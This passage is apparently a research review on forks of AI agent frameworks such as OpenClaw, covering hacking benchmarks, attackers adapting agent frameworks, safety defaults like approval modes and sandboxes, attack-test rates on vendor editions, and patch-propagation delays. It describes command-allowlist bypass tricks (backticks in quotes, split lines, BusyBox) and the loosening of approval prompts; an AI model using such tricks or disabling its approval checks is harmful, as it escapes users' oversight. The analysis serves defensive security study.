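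Coding scores may not predict how much a framework helps with hacking, so several groups have run similar tests on security exercises. In most of these exercises, the agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran five frameworks on 33 such exercises with the same mid-range model. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both general coding tools, each solved 15. CAI, a specialised security framework, solved only 7, although it had a spending limit of $10 per exercise. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, so bias towards their own product is unlikely to explain the ranking.

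Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested a derivative of CAI with just 1,344 lines of code. They made it by having a model repeatedly rewrite the program, keeping each new version only if it scored higher on practice exercises. The derivative solved 10 of the 33 test exercises, including two that CAI, Claude Code and Codex all missed. The practice exercises came from the same collection as the test, which may have helped its score. Four frameworks running side by side and sharing what they found solved 19. The researchers chose a mid-range model because they expected a stronger one to solve the easier exercises in any framework, which would hide the differences between frameworks.

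*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source frameworks for penetration testing (authorised simulated attacks) on 22 web-security exercises. All the frameworks used DeepSeek v3.2 and attempted each exercise twice. Two general coding agents with simple prompts scored 72 and 69 out of 130 points, higher than most of the specialised frameworks.

Extra tools and reference material often didn't improve performance. CyberStrikeAI, one of the 13, scored about the same with a reduced set of tools as with the full set. Removing the built-in library of security knowledge raised one framework's score from 42 to 57 and another's from 83 to 90, because the library had often led the agents to pursue the wrong weakness. Tools or documents added to a fork therefore don't necessarily make it more capable.

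Specialisation may matter more on longer jobs. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested several frameworks in the same environment as human professionals. ARTEMIS, a specialised framework that ran up to eight agents at once, clearly outperformed the others, including Codex and Claude Code. The other frameworks couldn't keep working for more than ten hours and mostly reported the kind of flaw that an automated scanner finds. The paper attributes part of ARTEMIS's lead to its design, and the difference between two versions of ARTEMIS to their models. General agents have since become better at long tasks.

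### Attacks with open frameworks

Attackers have already adapted public frameworks for real operations. ClawBeat's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense* (2026), a summary of a TechRadar article, describes a system built from OpenClaw and Hermes that attacked government bodies in Asia. Researchers at the security company Dream discovered it. Eight agents working in parallel compromised 85 government accounts in 12 waves over four days. After a failed attempt, the system searched for information about other weaknesses and tried again. Although ClawBeat's account is second-hand, it describes the clearest case here of attackers turning a general-purpose assistant framework into an attack tool.

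CyberStrikeAI needed less adaptation because its developers built it for security testing. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought the project in September and withdrew the public version in November because attackers were using it. The security company Kaspersky investigated one campaign in which attackers used it against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. It helped them move from exploring a network to controlling the whole domain. Italian and Swiss authorities also warned in November about automated attacks with CyberStrikeAI and similar tools, including DeepSeek Harness, one of the general-purpose frameworks in Zheng and colleagues' coding test.

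An attacker can run CyberStrikeAI as published, so its misuse shows the danger of open frameworks more than that of modified forks. The system Dream found is better evidence about modification.

Attackers also need a model and computing power, and some steal both. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group has seen attackers take access keys for AI services and run their own AI work on victims' cloud accounts. Google suspects that one group with links to China broke into cloud systems to run an open-weight model where no model provider could monitor it. A criminal group used a multi-agent framework to carry out the six-hour operation in the headline. The operation illustrates the speed that such software offers, though a well-resourced group could also write its own framework.

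### What a fork adds when the upstream is public

Whether a fork makes such attacks more likely depends on what its users would have done without it. Most forks arguably make little difference to that risk, because anyone who can download the fork can usually download the upstream too, and a capable coding agent can make many of the same modifications on request. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that attackers may not need a specialised framework. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an inexperienced attacker breached 14 companies with the help of those two mainstream products.

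But this assumes that people can do for themselves what the fork's developer did for them, and many can't. The companies behind the vendor editions evidently expect installation to put off many potential users, and a tool in a language someone doesn't read may be useless to them even if the code is free. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the same upstream and the same model solved either 19.3% or 71.2% of the tasks depending on a piece of connecting code. A person who couldn't write that code would gain a lot from a fork that included it. CSIRT Italia, the Italian government's incident-response team, has similarly warned that agentic tools let even poorly organised groups of attackers reach a level that used to depend on skilled operators, according to The Hacker News.

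The case Fadilpašić describes supports both arguments. The attacker did not need a fork, but did need a capable agent that someone had made easy to use. The fixed-model tests can't settle which argument is right, because researchers installed and configured every framework before the agents began. A better test would give people with little technical skill the same model and either the upstream framework or a fork, then compare how far they got.

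Until someone runs that test, the most plausible view is that a fork adds little for skilled users and most for unskilled users who have no equally convenient alternative. The difference between the two groups is probably shrinking as coding agents do more of the work of installing and modifying software.

What a fork adds can also change after it appears. CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks on GitHub before ThreatBook removed it, and independent copies are still online. An unchanged copy gave users nothing new while the original was public, but newcomers can now get the open-source version only from one of these copies.

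## How forks weaken, keep or strengthen safety features

Removing a safety feature from a fork changes little for most users unless the feature was on by default in the upstream project. TechSpot (2026) listed several security improvements in OpenClaw 2.0, the large release of August 2026, but noted that sandboxing "remains off by default". OpenClaw's documentation from May already described three sandbox settings: "off", "all", and "non-main", which confines group chats and other side conversations but lets the owner's main chat run commands on the computer itself. A fork that leaves the sandbox off therefore keeps OpenClaw's default, and a developer can make the fork safer than the original by changing this one setting.

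### The baseline keeps moving

OpenClaw's developers also change the defaults from one release to the next. OpenClaw (2026) announced that in version 2026.3.31, a skill or plugin would by default no longer install if the built-in scan found critical problems in its code or failed to run. Days later, the developers loosened a different default in version 2026.4.2. OpenClaw (2026) announced that agents' commands would now run on the user's computer without approval prompts unless the user chose otherwise. The developers call this setting "YOLO mode".

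A fork of OpenClaw made between those two releases and never updated would seem to have stricter approvals than today's upstream, even though its owner did nothing to strengthen them. A fork made a week earlier would lack the install check, as if somebody had removed it. A fair comparison therefore uses the upstream version the fork branched from, which Git's history normally shows.

OpenClaw's approval default affects more than whether the user is prompted. *Exec approvals* describes five modes. "Deny" blocks every command on the host computer, "allowlist" runs only listed commands, and "ask" prompts the user about unlisted ones. "Auto" sends unlisted commands to an automatic reviewer before involving the user, and "full" runs everything. YOLO mode combines "full" with prompts turned off, and also skips a check for disguised commands and another that can reject a script before it runs.

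OpenClaw keeps a second copy of the approval policy in a file on the computer that runs the commands, and applies whichever copy is stricter. A user who has set that file to "always ask" would still see prompts after switching to a fork with looser defaults, if the fork reads the same file. A new user has no such file and gets the fork's defaults.

The protections a fork can take away from everyone who installs it are the ones that are on by default. One is the install check. Another protects the gateway, which holds OpenClaw's chat connections and passwords. According to OpenClaw, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer by default, and it cannot be opened to a network without working authentication. Sandboxes are also blocked from opening a list of credential and system folders, and no setting can disable that list.

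Removing the folder list requires editing the code, and in a public fork other people could see the edit. But users can turn off approval prompts with a single command that OpenClaw documents, so those who find the prompts annoying have little reason to fork the program. A search of forks would therefore miss most people who run OpenClaw without the prompts. Removing a safeguard from the code makes more sense for a developer who plans to give the program to others, and those people may never learn that the original had it.

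A fork can also fall behind the original project's safety features without anyone weakening it. OpenClaw 2.0 masks requests for passwords and keys so they don't enter the chat history or the model's context. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the installer stops before exposing OpenClaw to a network without authentication. Users can now revoke a recurring task's standing permissions. When a user has approved a command that runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script is still the one the user reviewed. A fork from July has none of these improvements until its owner merges them, which may be a lot of work, since Rudolph estimates that the release contains about half of all the pull requests OpenClaw has ever merged.

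### Rules that people change in skills

Wu and colleagues come closest to counting how often people loosen or tighten an agent's rules in a fork. They sorted the 1,126 skill adaptations into categories that include several kinds of rule change, and scanned the added text for security-sensitive content.

| Change | Share of adaptations | Share after adjusting for repository size | Repositories where it occurs |
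|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a rule about what the agent must or must not do | 14.6% | 10.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Weakens or removes a constraint | 9.2% | 6.3% | 3 of 6 |
| Adds a safety or security guardrail | 1.9% | 1.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Adds text that matches a security-sensitive pattern | 18.6% | Not given | Not given |

The adjusted figures give less weight to superpowers, which supplied 62% of the adaptations. With or without the adjustment, people added firm rules more often than they relaxed them. One adaptation can do both, so the difference between the two figures is not the share of forks that became stricter.

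A relaxed constraint may have nothing to do with safety. If someone deletes a coding skill's rule that the agent must write a test before any code, because it slows the work down, that counts as a relaxed constraint. So does deleting "require explicit confirmation before deletion" from a file-management skill, which is much more worrying. The published percentages combine both kinds of edit. They also don't separate added safety rules from other added rules, many of which probably concern style or workflow.

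The share of people who removed safety rules could also be higher than 9.2%. Wu and colleagues have a category for adding guardrails but none for removing them, so they could have classified a deleted confirmation step as either a relaxed constraint or a removed step in the procedure, depending on how the skill's author phrased it. They also excluded forks whose owners deleted a whole skill, even if the skill's only purpose was to keep the agent careful.

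The 1.9% probably understates safety additions, for a similar reason. Two other categories cover edits that make the agent ask for the user's consent and edits that add safety checks to a script. Neither is among the ten most common changes, and the paper gives no separate figure for them.

About 24% of adaptations changed the policies in a skill, and 16% changed both the policies and the steps of the task. Roughly two-thirds of policy changes therefore came with changes to the steps, so a reviewer looking for a lost safeguard usually has to find it among other edits.

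Developers' commit messages are little help in identifying what they changed. Wu and colleagues compared 277 sets of commit messages with the edits they described. On average, the messages covered 63% of the kinds of change in the edit, and about 60% of the changes they mentioned were not in the edit. Some of that mismatch may come from the labelling, but someone who searched commit messages for "remove approval" would still miss a lot.

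### What the security scan found

Wu and colleagues searched for security-sensitive content using text patterns that other researchers had written for checking skills. They counted an adaptation if any line the developer added matched a pattern. Of the 1,126 adaptations, 209 met this criterion (18.6%, 95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.9%). Another 14 matched only in lines the developer had deleted.

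References to passwords, keys and other sensitive files accounted for most of the matches and appeared in 149 adaptations. Requests to outside websites appeared in 66, commands that install software for the whole computer in 40, and destructive or privileged commands in 28. These counts overlap because one adaptation can match several patterns.

The scan marks places for a person to check. It can't find vulnerabilities, because it doesn't run the skill or interpret its text. An instruction never to open the password file could match the same pattern as an instruction to open it, so some matches may be added guardrails. Wu and colleagues had to change one pattern before using it because it matched the word "token", which in a skill usually means a piece of text that a model processes and only occasionally a login credential.

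About 73% of the matches were in SKILL.md, the file with the agent's instructions, or in accompanying documentation, and only 18% were in scripts. Reviewers who check only code would miss most of these matches. Unlike documentation in ordinary software, a sentence in SKILL.md can change what the software does, because an agent may follow it as an instruction. However, the patterns were originally designed for source code, so they are probably less reliable on prose.

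Wu and colleagues found that 18.6% of adaptations actively inject security-sensitive patterns. Their introduction overstates this by describing it as nearly a fifth of forks, when most forks contain no adaptation. The 209 adaptations that inject these patterns come from at most about 0.3% of the 67,264 forks in the sample. The 0.3% figure is the better guide for someone who picks a fork of these repositories at random, while 18.6% is more useful to a reviewer who has already found a modified skill.

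### Attack tests on OpenClaw and five vendor editions

Changes in text don't show how an agent will behave, so attack tests are also useful. Wang and colleagues ran 205 attack cases, which allow the most detailed comparison. They tested OpenClaw twice, with different models.

| Product | Model | Successful attacks | Rate | Weakest area apart from information gathering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | Not named | 33 | 16.1% | Evading detection, 5 of 28 |
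| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 19.5% | Gaining privileges, 2 of 10, and causing damage, 3 of 15 |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 24.4% | Stealing credentials, 4 of 14 |
| ArkClaw | Not named | 61 | 29.8% | Running malicious code, 7 of 12 |
| KimiClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 41.0% | Spreading to other computers, 8 of 12 |
| AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | 102 | 49.8% | Acquiring attack tools, 10 of 14 |
| QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 | 55.1% | Stealing credentials, 12 of 14 |

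These rates are out of the 205 cases. Wang and colleagues give slightly lower rates in their summary, apparently because they divided by 206.

Four of the five vendor editions did worse than OpenClaw with either model, and the fifth, MaxClaw, did better than OpenClaw with either. These results don't establish that repackaging usually weakens OpenClaw, because most of the products ran different models, and a model's refusals affect the result. AutoClaw may also have run on a different operating system from OpenClaw. The examples of successful attacks on AutoClaw mostly use Windows commands, while those on OpenClaw use Linux ones.

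Tencent gave QClaw more protection than OpenClaw has by default. Wang and colleagues describe a security layer that includes a sandbox from PC Manager, Tencent's security program for Windows. Yet QClaw had the highest attack rate of all, and attempts to smuggle data out succeeded in 12 of 15 cases. If the agent needs the user's files and an internet connection for its normal work, a sandbox that allows both may not stop it from sending those files to the wrong place.

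### The same model in OpenClaw and KimiClaw

Only one pair of products used the same model, Kimi K2.5. In that pair, KimiClaw did far worse than the other product in the cases about spreading to other computers, but the results across all cases were less one-sided.

| Attack category | Cases | OpenClaw | KimiClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Acquiring attack tools | 14 | 2 | 8 |
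| Getting initial access | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Running malicious code | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Keeping access | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Gaining privileges | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Evading detection | 28 | 6 | 8 |
| Stealing credentials | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Exploring the system | 29 | 14 | 20 |
| Spreading to other computers | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Collecting data | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Smuggling data out | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Causing damage | 15 | 2 | 5 |
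| All categories | 205 | 50 | 84 |

The success rates for spreading to other computers, 8.33% in OpenClaw and 66.67% in KimiClaw, represent 1 of 12 cases and 8 of 12 cases. If the product made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1 time in 100. But this is the widest gap in 13 categories, and the chance of finding at least one such gap among 13 is closer to 1 in 10.

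The totals, 84 successes for KimiClaw and 50 for OpenClaw, are firmer evidence. Many of these successes only involved reading a computer's network settings or listing its running programs, which administrators do every day. But without reconnaissance and system exploration, KimiClaw has 50 successes and OpenClaw has 24, out of 162 cases. KimiClaw's rate is still about twice OpenClaw's, so harmless-looking commands don't explain the difference.

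Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the framework layer, and suggest that KimiClaw coordinates tools more deeply, continues longer through multi-step tasks and runs with more permissive settings. These explanations are plausible, but they weren't tested separately. The paper also doesn't specify whether KimiClaw ran in Moonshot's cloud or through a local OpenClaw installation. A cloud machine may have network tools already installed and let the agent act as administrator, while a local test machine may do neither. The same attack could then succeed on one machine and fail on the other, even if the code were identical.

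Settings could have the same effect. Wang and colleagues published their results in April 2026, the month OpenClaw dropped approval prompts by default, but they do not report which version of OpenClaw they used or its approval mode. If their copy still asked for approval and nobody gave it, OpenClaw would have looked safer than the version people could install a few weeks later.

KimiClaw disclosed credentials in two cases, compared with OpenClaw's four, and allowed no data exfiltration. These better results also don't necessarily show that the agent itself was safer, because Moonshot's keyword filter may have blocked some of the attacks before they reached it.

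It is also unclear what counted as a success. The example of KimiClaw spreading to other computers is an attempted login to another server, which may have counted even if the login failed. The one success in this category for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini is a scan for other computers on the network, but a similar scan by KimiClaw is listed as an example of exploring the system. Wang and colleagues mention more than 1,200 test rounds in all, which suggests that they ran most cases only once, even though agents often behave differently when they repeat a task.

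Even with these problems, the test is a reason to check vendor editions separately. Changing the model in OpenClaw from GPT-5.4 mini to Kimi K2.5 added 10 successful attacks, while moving from OpenClaw to KimiClaw with the same model added 34. One pair of products can't establish a general rule, but it does show that a good result for OpenClaw can't be assumed to hold for a product built on it. Researchers would have to run both programs on identical machines with the same model, permissions and approval settings to find out how much of the difference comes from the code.

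### Derivatives built to be safer

Some developers copied OpenClaw's design because they thought the original was unsafe. ClawClones (2026), a site that compares OpenClaw-style agents, describes NanoClaw as a response to OpenClaw's lack of true isolation. OpenClaw runs everything in one process and relies on permission checks inside the program, so a mistake in one check can expose the rest. NanoClaw runs each agent in its own Linux container, so the operating system enforces the boundary and a mistake in NanoClaw's code is less likely to give the agent access to the whole computer.

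IronClaw, a rebuild in the programming language Rust by the blockchain and AI developer NEAR, focuses on restricting tools and protecting credentials. According to ClawClones' *Technical Assessment Report*, it runs untrusted tools in WebAssembly, a format that isolates programs. Each tool gets only the permissions IronClaw grants it and can contact only approved websites, so a malicious tool that obtained a password could send it only to one of those sites. IronClaw also checks for leaks.

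NVIDIA's NemoClaw adds protection around OpenClaw without replacing it, by running it inside NVIDIA's sandbox software, OpenShell. NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026) lists the additional restrictions. NemoClaw makes the agent's home folder and OpenClaw's folder read-only, and lets the agent write only in a few places. It withholds the host computer's sensitive settings from the agent. It also removes compilers and network-probing tools from the agent's environment, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to build attack software or look for other machines.

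The United Nations University (UNU) describes a similar approach for organisations. By default, OpenClaw shares one context between all its users, which suits a personal assistant but could expose one colleague's information to another. UNU's solution adds isolation around OpenClaw without changing its code, so an organisation can keep installing upstream updates. The owner of a heavily modified fork may have to merge each update by hand.

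FlowHunt's *OpenClaw vs IronClaw vs NemoClaw* also traces IronClaw and NemoClaw to OpenClaw's security problems, although FlowHunt sells its own automation software. There is good evidence that developers designed these products to be safer, but less evidence of how much safer they are. ClawClones gives IronClaw a security score of 94, NanoClaw 92 and OpenClaw about 55, but it bases these scores on the products' features, not on attack tests. One page on the site rates NanoClaw's protection of outside connections at 8, and another rates it at 9. SafeClaw, one of the two projects with the top score of 95, doesn't use a language model.

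SafeClaw's score points to a problem with measuring safety alone. An agent that can't open a mailbox won't leak its contents, but it also can't find a receipt in it. Independent attack tests have begun to include hardened versions of OpenClaw, which are safer partly because they can do less. A useful comparison would test each product on ordinary tasks as well as attacks and report both results.

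OpenClaw can now provide some of the same isolation itself. Its sandbox can use Docker, Podman or OpenShell, and according to OpenClaw, people who already run OpenShell don't need to run the whole program inside it. A hardened derivative offers less than its advertising suggests to someone who would configure isolation themselves. But most people probably never change the defaults, and for them a product that starts with isolation on is an improvement.

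Later forks may not keep that improvement. A NanoClaw user who finds the container inconvenient can ask a coding agent to remove it, and there seem to be no figures on how many of NanoClaw's forks still isolate their agents.

### A count of removed safety features

No published study appears to have counted how often forks of an agent framework remove safety features. Wu and colleagues' figure of 9.2% is about text in skills and covers constraints of every kind. It corresponds to about 104 adaptations, or at most 0.15% of the forks they started with. Wang and colleagues studied behaviour, but in five commercial products, which provide little evidence about the tens of thousands of forks made by individuals. Forks may commonly remove safeguards, but neither study supports that claim.

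The missing study looks feasible for OpenClaw. Probably a few thousand forks at most have published changes, if forks follow the pattern in skill repositories. Researchers could compare each of these with the upstream version it came from and select those that change the code or default settings for approvals, the sandbox, the install check, network authentication or the list of forbidden folders. The folder list would be a good place to start, because users can't switch it off without modifying the software.

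People would have to read the edits, because a program that only counts deleted safety code could misclassify them. Suppose a developer deletes the approval prompts and runs every command in a container with no network connection. The program would record the fork as less safe, although the new arrangement might be safer. Researchers would need separate categories for features that a developer removed, loosened, replaced or strengthened, and two people should classify each edit independently. Running the fork and its upstream on the same machine with the same model would show whether the edit makes a difference in practice.

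Such a study would still miss private forks, vendor editions with unpublished code, and everyone who turned the prompts off in their own settings. It would also need to estimate how many people run each fork, which a fork's GitHub page doesn't show. A hundred abandoned forks without an install check may put nobody at risk, while one popular fork with the same edit could affect thousands of people.

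## Why security fixes reach copies late

Even if nobody weakens a fork, it becomes less secure over time because people keep finding flaws in the code it inherited. When OpenClaw's developers fix a flaw, each fork still has it until its own maintainer brings the fix over, a process that researchers call patch propagation. Meanwhile, attackers can read about the flaw as soon as OpenClaw's developers publish it.

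### From a published flaw to a fixed fork

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical flaw in OpenClaw's optional command allowlist. The allowlist checked the text of each command but missed anything in backticks inside double quotes. The shell, the program that runs commands, also runs whatever is in those backticks. An approved command that prints a line of text could therefore contain a second command that deletes files.

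Someone who finds a flaw like this normally reports it privately to the developers, who fix it and publish a security advisory. The advisory describes the flaw and usually names the version that fixes it. The maintainer of a fork then has to notice the advisory, judge whether it applies, adapt the fix and release it.

Fork maintainers can easily miss an advisory because it often names only the upstream project. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks*, studied Neovim, a variant fork of the text editor Vim. Public databases listed the two programs' shared flaws only under Vim, so a scanner that looks up programs by name would not have warned Neovim's users.

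Scanning the code itself is not a reliable substitute. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two common scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on the pre-fix code for 217 OpenClaw advisories. Together the scanners flagged 31% of the flaws, even though any warning in a file that the fix changed counted as a detection. Custom rules raised CodeQL's share from 14% to 75%. But when the researchers checked 50 warnings from these rules on current OpenClaw code, 44 were false alarms.

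A maintainer who does see the advisory may not need the fix. For example, the backtick flaw may not matter in a fork whose owner has replaced the allowlist with a container. Pan and colleagues cite a study by Ren and colleagues that found 20.5% of patches needed porting between forked projects. At that rate, a maintainer would have to assess about five patches to find one that needs porting.

The maintainer can then merge everything new from the upstream or copy only the commit with the fix, which Git calls cherry-picking. Merging brings in all the fixes at once, but upstream changes may conflict with the fork's own, and there can be many of them. OpenClaw merged more than 500 pull requests a day in autumn 2026. Cherry-picking avoids most of these upstream changes, but the maintainer has to find the right commit. Zhang, Li and colleagues could not match 130 of 602 OpenClaw advisories to their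 fixes through a public vulnerability database. A maintainer could probably find some of these fixes by reading the code history, but that would take longer.

Even the right commit may not apply to a copy whose code has changed. Pan and colleagues collected 310 patches that Neovim's developers had ported from Vim, and Git's standard tool could not apply any of them unchanged because the two programs had diverged too far. The researchers' own tool, built on an early open code model called StarCoder, reproduced the developers' version of 131 patches. Current coding agents would probably do much better and shorten this step, but they won't help a maintainer who never learns of the flaw.

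Users can learn from a security advisory that they need to update, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw in every copy that lacks the fix. In January 2022 a public database listed a high-severity flaw in Vim, with links to the fix and to a working demonstration of the flaw. Neovim, a fork of Vim, still had the flaw 64 days later. An attacker who exploits such a delay can reach a fork's users without tricking anyone into installing a malicious copy.

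Those 64 days are Neovim's exposure window for that flaw, the time from public disclosure to the derivative's own fix. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) credits a similar concept, the "window of vulnerability", to Arbaugh and colleagues. Users may remain at risk after the window closes, until they install the fix. The same paper cites an estimate that about 40% of the computers running Parity, an Ethereum program, were still vulnerable a month after an advisory.

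### Delays in cryptocurrencies and text editors

Most measurements of these delays come from older kinds of software. In *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2022) tracked 47 Bitcoin patches across five cryptocurrencies forked from Bitcoin. Of these, 37 fixed security flaws, and the rest were improvements or fixes for other network bugs.

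Git's history often doesn't show when a fork received a patch. Many developers update a fork by rebasing, which reapplies the fork's own changes on top of newer upstream code. The upstream patch keeps its original date, so the fork can appear to have had it all along. Andreina and colleagues therefore used GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity, to recover the versions that rebasing had replaced. For each patch, they estimated one arrival date from the fork's commits, another from its logged activity and a third from its releases, then used the earliest.

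Dash usually took 200 to 400 days to adopt a patch. Typical delays ranged from about 100 to 500 days for Litecoin and from 50 to 600 for Dogecoin. These estimates could be too high if a fork's developers wrote their own fix, because the method would miss it and record only the later arrival of Bitcoin's version. Using the earliest date can also make a fork look faster than it was. Dogecoin released one Bitcoin change after 958 days, while its commits suggested 244 days and its activity log suggested 147.

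The other two forks, Digibyte and Monacoin, seem to have adopted patches in batches. Bitcoin's developers wrote one patch against a network attack in February 2014 and two more in November 2015. According to Andreina and colleagues' figures, all three reached Digibyte in the first days of February 2017, after 1,089, 437 and 431 days. Each delay apparently depended on when Digibyte's developers next updated their code, not on how urgent the patch was.

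A long delay doesn't always mean a long exposure window. In September 2017 Bitcoin's developers fixed a flaw that could let a malicious proxy server run code on a user's computer, but they didn't disclose the flaw until June 2019. Four of the forks had the fix within 151 days of the flaw's discovery, before it was disclosed, so they had no exposure window. Dash adopted the fix in November 2019, 150 days after disclosure. Counting exposure from disclosure slightly understates the risk to the other four, because a careful reader of Bitcoin's public code could have spotted the fix in 2017.

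Neovim's maintainers handled security fixes much faster than other patches. Pan and colleagues identified 6,487 patches that Neovim had taken from Vim in just over nine years, and nearly half of them arrived more than 180 days late. For the 134 security patches, the median delay was 37 days, although more than a quarter took over three months. More than 70% of the security patches arrived after the flaw was public. Neovim is probably a favourable case, since it is popular and its developers routinely port Vim's patches and label each one.

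Many forks seem never to take updates. In *Reuse and maintenance practices among divergent forks in three software ecosystems*, Businge, Openja and colleagues (2022) studied forks that developers had published as separate products in Google's app store or a public package registry. They looked for commits that had passed from the original project to the fork.

| Ecosystem | Pairs of original and fork | Forks that merged or rebased from the original | Forks that cherry-picked from it |
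|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 54 | 33% | 9% |
| .NET | 590 | 18% | 2.5% |
| JavaScript | 10,357 | 11% | 0.9% |

These figures cover all kinds of changes, so they don't show how many security fixes the forks missed. They also leave out code that someone copied by hand. Some of the original projects may have had nothing new for the forks to merge.

*PaReco*, by Ramkisoen, Businge and colleagues, looked for missing fixes in 182 pairs of upstream projects and forks, where both had continued for at least six months after their last synchronisation. For each upstream bug fix, their tool searched the fork's latest code for the faulty lines and the corrected ones. Of 2,111 fixes that seemed relevant to a fork, the fork lacked 957, already had 1,062 and had applied 92 in part. The missing fixes were on average a year old, and the final delays would be longer because the fixes had still not been applied.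 That average includes a small number of fixes that upstreams had missed from their forks.

Forks that had stopped synchronising still had about half of the relevant fixes, perhaps because their developers had copied the code by hand or fixed the same bug independently. The low merge rates that Businge and colleagues reported may therefore make forks look more neglected than they are.

### How far behind a fork of OpenClaw falls

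OpenClaw discloses security flaws at a much higher rate than these older projects. Pan and colleagues found 175 security records for Vim over about nine years, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues found 602 advisories for OpenClaw in the 105 days from 31 January to 15 May 2026. Some of OpenClaw's advisories may describe problems too minor to get a record for Vim, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

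The advisories came at an uneven rate. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 by 15 April and divided them into three waves, the first from a coordinated audit. Subtracting that total from the later one gives a rough figure for the following month.

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
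| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 April to 15 May | 132 | 4.4 |
| Whole period | 602 | 5.7 |

The second wave began while OpenClaw's own developers were still merging fixes from the first. A fork's maintainer would have had to keep up with the same fixes, probably with far fewer people.

Suppose that maintainer merges everything from OpenClaw every 30 days. The fork is up to date just after a merge and 30 days behind just before the next one, so on average it is 15 days behind. At about 5.7 advisories a day, it lacks about 86 published fixes on average and about 172 just before a merge. About a third of the 446 advisories for which Zhang, Li and colleagues had severity ratings were high or critical. If the missing fixes follow the same proportion, about 28 of the 86 would be for high or critical flaws.

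The same calculation, advisories per day multiplied by the average delay in days, works for other merge schedules. A fork that merges every week lacks about 20 fixes on average, and one that merges every 90 days lacks about 258. If a fork of OpenClaw took an average of 37 days to apply each fix, the median for Neovim's security patches, it would lack about 210.

The example assumes a steady rate of advisories. If the late-February rate had continued, the fork that merges every 30 days would have been missing about 190 fixes on average.

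The average of 86 is also correct only if every advisory applies to the fork, which is unlikely. Suwansathit and colleagues found that 119 of the 470 advisories concerned the code that receives messages from 15 chat services, each of which has its own checks on who may send orders. A fork that supports only Telegram could ignore many of them. If only 20.5% of the advisories applied, as Ren and colleagues found for patches in general, the average would fall to about 18. If the share were about 76%, the proportion of Vim's security patches that Neovim ported, the average would be about 66.

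Finally, the example assumes that OpenClaw releases each fix on the day it publishes the advisory, and that the fork's maintainer can merge and release it immediately. If OpenClaw released every fix a week before the advisory, some forks would merge it before the flaw became public. The average exposure window would shrink from 15 days to about 9, and the number of published fixes missing from the fork would fall from 86 to about 51. A difficult merge would lengthen the window and increase the number of missing fixes.

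Many of the missing fixes may be for flaws that are hard to exploit alone, but attackers can combine them. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high severity in its advisory, that together let an attacker run code on the host computer without logging in. A maintainer who ported only critical fixes to save time would leave all three flaws in place.

Nobody appears to have measured how long OpenClaw's derivatives take to adopt its fixes. Wang and colleagues tested how vendor editions behaved under attack, not which of OpenClaw's fixes they lacked. Li and colleagues cite reports that more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet and that attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. Those reports are evidence that many people run software without the latest fixes, but they don't distinguish OpenClaw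 itself from its forks.

Researchers already have much of what they need to measure the delays. Zhang, Li and colleagues have collected the faulty code behind 446 advisories, and searching public forks for that code would show which fixes are missing. Ramkisoen and colleagues have carried out a similar search, but their tool would need to be adapted because it can't read OpenClaw's TypeScript code.

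### Why rewrites repeat some of the same flaws

Rewrites such as ZeroClaw and nanobot don't inherit OpenClaw's coding mistakes, so their developers have no OpenClaw patches to port. But they may have made the same design decisions that led to some of OpenClaw's flaws.

OpenClaw's command allowlist relies on a command's text showing what the command will do. Suwansathit and colleagues trace a family of flaws to that assumption. An attacker can split a command across two lines, shorten an option's name so that the check doesn't recognise it, or use BusyBox, a single program that contains many common commands. OpenClaw's developers can block each trick with a separate fix, and a fork can port those fixes. A rewrite that also checks commands by their text could be open to the same tricks, even if its developers used a different programming language and have never seen OpenClaw's code.

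Dong and colleagues studied how often such repetition happens across AI software. They collected 688 projects for building and running AI systems and 251 published vulnerabilities, and found similar flaws in projects that do similar jobs. For instance, 11 of the vulnerabilities, spread across seven projects, let an attacker make a server fetch an address the attacker chose.

The clearest example involves LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two programs for training models. Both let users choose an adapter, a small file that modifies a model, and loaded it with a function that can execute code hidden in the file. LLaMA-Factory passed the user's choice directly to that function, while ms-swift put it into a command and ran it. A search for copied code would probably not connect the two programs, but an attacker could exploit both with a malicious adapter.

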